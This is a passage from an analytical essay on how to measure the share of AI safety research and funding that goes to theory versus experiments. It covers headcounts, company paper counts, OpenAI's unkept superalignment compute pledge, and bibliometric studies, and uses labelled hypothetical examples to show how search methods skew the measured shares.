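These predictions have held up fairly well. One was that companies would do more research on control if outsiders showed that it was promising, and by 2025 Arb listed control teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic also tested lie detectors on a collection of dishonest models, which is close to the model-organisms approach. Few if any of the 2025 outputs that Arb names under the three companies have titles that suggest a proof or a formal model. The review does include theory elsewhere, such as a new form of debate that Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind worked on with Geoffrey Irving.

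### Later counts of company research

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) builds partly on Delaney's data. It counts 383 company papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, nearly five times Delaney's 80. It covers more years, adds Meta and Microsoft, includes the effects of AI products already in use, and requires only one author from a company. Like Delaney, it finds the companies' work concentrated in a few areas, mainly alignment and testing.

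Their method is poorly suited to finding theoretical research. For Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, they searched for papers whose title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "transformer" or "GPT". A mathematical paper about agents in general would probably use none of these terms there, so the search would miss it.

Strauss and colleagues criticise companies for prioritising "theoretical" research, by which they mean research that examines models in isolation rather than in everyday use. They would classify a laboratory test of whether a model deceives people as theoretical, although it is an experiment. Anyone who used their criticism to estimate the theory share would therefore be counting experiments as theory.

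A more recent count, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026), covers 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. Finke used a language model to classify each item as safety work or not from its title. The safety share seemed to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic.

A commenter pointed out that Finke had not searched Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes many safety posts, so the fall may partly come from where Anthropic posts its work. Another objected that companies publish little of their research on making leading models more capable, whereas DeepMind freely publishes its work in other sciences. The denominator is therefore not comparable across companies. Finke accepted the point about the blog and planned a second version. The count doesn't separate theory from experiments, but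 it shows how a change in publishing habits can look like a change in research.

### Computing power

McAleese thought his total was probably too low because doubling salaries leaves little for computing. Doubling a $300,000 salary adds $300,000, of which 30% goes to taxes and benefits and the remaining $210,000 has to cover everything else.

A public pledge by OpenAI shows how much larger the computing bill could be. In July 2023, it announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and dedicated 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem, to be used over four years (OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023)). It expected many teams to contribute, so the pledge was not only for the new team.

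The following May, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that the company had never kept the promise. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that the team had received nothing close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but managers routinely turned the team down. By the time the article appeared, OpenAI had disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members after its leaders left. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

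One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The possibilities that the source mentioned would then give alignment very different amounts:

| Meaning of the pledge | First year | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 20 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 | 20 |

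Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 investigation by the *New Yorker*, puts the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That share would break the promise under the first two meanings. It would be about right for the first year under the third, although OpenAI disbanded the team long before the final year, when most of the computing would have been due.

For 25 researchers paid $300,000 each, McAleese's model gives a cost of $15 million a year, of which about $5 million is for computing, offices and other expenses. If the computing power in the pledge cost $1 billion a year to run (an invented figure), 20% of it would cost $200 million and 1% would cost $10 million. The same 25 people could therefore represent about $20 million or more than $200 million of safety spending, depending on their share of the computing power, and a headcount would not show the difference.

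Most of this money would be for experiments. The team's best-known result, from December 2023, came from experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, later resigned and complained that the team had struggled for computing power. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, replied with an account of their approach to safety. Kahn describes that approach as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future ones safe.

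### When models do some of the research

Arb labels its percentages of safety staff "not counting the AIs". That qualification matters more as models take over parts of the work, because the companies can then expand research by running more models instead of hiring more people.

In an early use of AI for safety research, the superalignment team had GPT-4 write explanations of what individual neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 do. A person would need a long time to explain thousands of neurons, but a model can do it for the cost of the computing. Delaney and colleagues expected in 2024 that safety research would increasingly use AI in this way, and thought the companies were especially well placed to do so because they can use their own models before release. Google DeepMind now has a team for automated alignment research.

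Suppose a safety team has ten people who each cost $1 million a year, and the team raises its annual spending on running models as research assistants from $1 million to $20 million. Its total cost rises from $11 million to $30 million, and it may be running several times as many experiments, but every count of researchers still records ten FTEs.

The spending would also be hard to value. A company might record its models' work at the cost of running the chips, at the price a customer would pay, or not at all if researchers share the chips with product teams. An outside group would have to pay the customer's price, so the same experiment could cost different amounts depending on who ran it.

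Automation could raise or lower theory's share of spending. In the earlier example, only the empirical researchers used computing power, and theory received 1.4% of the money. If each empirical researcher spent another $200,000 on AI assistants, theory's share would fall to 0.9%. If instead each theorist spent $200,000 a year on models that search for proofs, while the number of theorists and the empirical researchers' costs stayed the same, theory's share would double to 2.8%.

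## What counts of papers and posts show

Papers and posts are easier to collect than budgets. Most are free to read and dated, and the abstract usually shows what kind of work the researchers did. Counting papers and posts also captures work by people who don't appear in grant databases or staff lists, such as students and volunteers.

A count of papers, however, measures theory's share of output. Converting that to a share of funding requires assuming that a theoretical paper costs about as much as an empirical one, that theorists and experimenters publish the same fraction of their work in the places the compiler searches, and that the two groups take about the same time to publish.

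### Equal budgets, unequal output

Suppose funders give $6 million a year to theorists and $6 million to experimenters. A theorist costs $200,000 a year and an experimenter $300,000, as in the earlier example. A theoretical paper takes one person two years, and an empirical paper takes half a year. Theorists put a third of their work on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers without waiting for peer review, and the rest only on internet forums. Experimenters put 90% of theirs on arXiv.

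| | Theory | Experiments | Theory share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $6 million | $6 million | 50% |
| Researchers | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Finished pieces of work | 15 | 40 | 27% |
| On arXiv | 5 | 36 | 12% |
| Only on forums | 10 | 4 | 71% |

These figures are invented, but none is outlandish. The measured share ranges from 12% to 71% even though the money is always split evenly.

If theoretical work takes longer to appear than experiments, counts can show a shift between the two that didn't happen in funding. For example, if funders doubled both budgets in 2024, and experiments took one year to appear and theory took three, theory's share of finished work would drop from 27% to 16% in 2025 and 2026, then return to 27% in 2027.

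A paper count could still track changes in funding if the cost per paper and publishing habits stayed the same. The ratio of theoretical to empirical papers would then be proportional to the ratio of their budgets. But publishing habits do change, as they did when MIRI began keeping most of its results private in 2017. A count of its papers would have missed much of its work just as its spending was growing.

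Output per person also varies a lot between kinds of empirical research. Arb Research lists 18 outputs each for iterative alignment and unlearning, but it estimates that iterative alignment has more than 500 FTEs and unlearning has 10 to 50. Iterative alignment therefore has at least ten times as many FTEs per listed output. The lists are only selections, but using them to estimate spending would give a badly wrong answer.

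### Papers and forum posts sorted by machine

Kirchner and colleagues' *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) is the main attempt to count both kinds of output together. They collected papers from arXiv and posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and discuss their work. Software then placed texts on similar subjects near one another and divided them into five groups. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes the groups roughly as follows:

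| Group | Subject |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Theoretical frameworks, including agent foundations, causal incentives and natural abstractions |
| Agent alignment | Systems trained to act in a simulated or real environment |
| Tool alignment | Systems that are not agents, including most work on language models and interpretability |
| Value alignment | Learning what people want and stopping AI systems from acting against it |
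| Governance | Social and political questions |

The foundations group has 988 texts, or 31% of the 3,201 in all five groups. The study lists only 2,845 texts from the Forum and arXiv, which would make the share 35%. Leaving out governance, which is not technical research, would raise the share further.

This share is much larger than in any of the headcounts. The reconstructions from McAleese's data put agent foundations at 4% to 8% of technical researchers in 2022. Part of the gap exists because the foundations group is broader than agent foundations. The texts also go back to years when theorists made up more of the field. Counting texts rather than people probably matters too, because a forum post can take an afternoon, while an empirical paper can take a team several months.

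Kirchner and colleagues chart how the groups changed over time but give no yearly numbers. They call foundations the historical origin of the field and describe several subfields emerging alongside one another as the field grew. If foundations came first, its share must have fallen as the others appeared, even if theorists were writing more each year.

The number of arXiv papers in the researchers' data dropped after 2019, but only because of how they had collected them. Their summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, explains that they then used a classifier to score the papers in arXiv's AI category and added those that scored above 75%, a cut-off they chose as a compromise between including irrelevant papers and missing relevant ones. With these papers added, the number rose rapidly instead. The extra papers also filled some of the space between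 foundations and agent alignment, so theory and experiments looked less sharply divided in the larger sample.

They also found that theoretical work tended to go to the Alignment Forum and applied work to arXiv. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents called the Forum their primary platform for sharing research. A search of arXiv alone would miss much of their work, including a larger share of theoretical than experimental research. Searching only the Forum would create the opposite bias.

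### Peer-reviewed papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, left the forums out. They searched two large indexes of scholarly publications for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search ended on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added 117. They read these and kept 383, which they sorted by method:

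| Method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical algorithms | 34 | 9% |
| Theoretical frameworks | 24 | 6% |
| Philosophical work | 15 | 4% |
| Applied algorithms | 115 | 30% |
| Simulated agents | 86 | 22% |
| Analysis frameworks, including benchmarks | 48 | 13% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 21 | 5% |
| Design frameworks, literature reviews and real-world tests | 40 | 10% |

The first three rows add up to 73 theoretical papers, or 19% of the 383 in the sample. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also define literature reviews as theoretical work, and adding the 12 reviews raises the share to 22%. A separate count in the same study gives 64 theoretical papers and 127 applied ones. That would make theory 34% of the count, but the count covers only half of the sample and includes some papers more than once. The 64 theoretical papers are 17% of all 383.

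Kasirzadeh (2025) writes in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that roughly two thirds of the papers propose or test concrete techniques. Some of the remaining papers probably offer benchmarks, for example, which are empirical by the definition used here, so it would be a mistake to count the whole remaining third as theory.

Very little of this theory is agent foundations. The papers on theoretical algorithms typically prove that a method's errors stay within limits, or that a system will obey a constraint. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh count mathematical work on the safety of rational agents among the 24 theoretical frameworks, so such work probably makes up at most 6% of the sample.

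The sample is also a poor match for the research that AI safety funders support. More of its papers (110) address noise and outliers than any other risk, for instance by making a classifier cope with wrongly labelled data. Philanthropists worried about AI takeover probably paid for few of those papers. The theory share here describes a wide field of engineering research, most of which has other funding. The study also does not split its yearly totals into theoretical and applied work, so it cannot show whether theory was declining.

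Searches of scholarly databases can exclude agent foundations altogether. Toner and Acharya (2022), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used a map of science that groups papers by their citations to one another in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. They used three summaries of recent progress to choose three areas to look for: robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be.

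They started with 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of their keywords and at least half were about AI. They cut the list to 13 by reading titles, then read samples of abstracts and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. The remaining eight clusters contained 15,197 papers, including 5,004 in the two interpretability clusters.

None of the eight is about agent foundations, but Toner and Acharya did not search for that topic, and they warn that the three areas do not cover all of AI safety. They also found a cluster on AI risks and the future of AI, which they describe in an appendix as less technical. The databases CSET lists as sources for the map are scholarly indexes, arXiv and similar collections, and do not include forums. Theorists who published mainly on the Alignment Forum would therefore hardly have appeared, even if the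 search had used keywords for their work.

The size of these clusters makes it hard to infer funding from them. McAleese counted about 300 technical AI safety researchers in 2022, and each would have had to write about 50 papers to produce all 15,197. Most of the authors must therefore be outside his count, and their papers are weak evidence of how AI safety donors divide their money.

### Events in the history of the field

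A genealogy of AI safety, posted in 2026 on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in the field, lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including new organisations, publications, grants and public statements. The share classed as "Foundations and strategy" fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, the steepest fall among the counts.

The first period has only nine events, so the 67% is six events. The last has 82, not counting grants, so the 6% is about five. As in the headcounts, the category stayed about the same size while the total grew, here ninefold.

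Agent foundations has always made up less than half of the category, which also includes forecasting, research on how AI systems could learn human values, and the kind of macrostrategy that the Future of Humanity Institute studied. Four of the six early events seem to be the founding of macrostrategy institutes. The other two are MIRI's founding and its turn to mathematical research in 2013.

| | 2005–2013 | 2024–2026 |
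|---|---|---|
| Foundations and strategy together | 67% | 6% |
| Agent foundations alone | 22% | 1% |

The only agent foundations event in the last period is MIRI's departure from the subject in 2024. Leaving out strategy therefore makes the fall proportionally steeper, from a much lower start, but the whole trend then depends on three events at one organisation.

The choice of events favours recent empirical work. The compiler searched recent years in much more detail than early ones, took many new organisations from McAleese's list, and took research milestones for 2024 and 2025 from the shallow review, so any bias in those two sources carries over. All the events before 2013 are foundings of organisations, compared with about 28% in the last period, so one early institute has the same weight as one later paper. The compiler warns that the number of events reflects how much was collected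 rather than how much happened.

The same project also compares the number of papers in each line of research with recorded grants, using arXiv searches for associated terms. Interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as expected from its roughly $1 million in grants, while agent foundations had fewer than expected.

Interpretability papers probably look extremely cheap because the grant table omits most of the money. Even the incomplete total from the 2024 shallow review was several times larger than the table's. The paper counts also depend on the search terms. Dropping the single word "interpretability", which also matched a lot of general machine learning, cut the interpretability count severalfold. A search for "agent foundations" misses older papers because the name is newer than the research.

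### Growth of the field and growth of the search

The shallow reviews contained about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. For the latest edition, Arb Research went through every arXiv paper on alignment, every post on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter. The totals alone do not show how many of the 500 extra links come from this wider search.

Multiplying the 300 links by a guess at how much output grew gives a rough estimate of how many the old search would have found in 2025.

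| Assumed growth in output | Links from the old search | Extra links from the wider search |
|---|---|---|
| 21%, McAleese's growth rate for researchers | 363 | 437 |
| 50%, the growth in links the year before | 450 | 350 |
| 74%, the growth in the genealogy's keyword count of safety papers | 522 | 278 |

The wider search accounts for more than half of the increase in all three cases. The third growth rate may be too high, since researchers could have started using the keywords more often.

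A wider search can also change the measured theory share. Suppose a field produces 100 theoretical and 900 empirical pieces of work every year. The compilers know most of the theorists personally, so at first they find 60 theoretical pieces but only 240 empirical ones. The next year they search systematically and find 80% of both kinds, so the measured theory share falls from 20% to 10% even though the field hasn't changed.

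| | Theoretical | Empirical | Total | Theory share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 60 | 240 | 300 | 20% |
| Wider search | 80 | 720 | 800 | 10% |

Theory's measured share halves even though the researchers did the same work. If the first search had instead covered arXiv well and the Forum badly, adding every Forum post would make theory's share appear to grow.

A thorough search still misses work that nobody has written up. Arb Research tries to include early-stage research in its review but admits that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that people can already write papers about. A theorist's unfinished attempt to define agency may exist only in private notes or shared drafts, which the review does not cover.

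Since the software behind the 2025 edition is public, someone could run the same search on papers and posts from 2023 and 2024, then have the same people label the results from all three years as theoretical or empirical. That would remove most of the growth in the counts that comes from searching more thoroughly. Estimating funding from these counts would still require an estimate of what each kind of paper costs, and none of these studies provides one.
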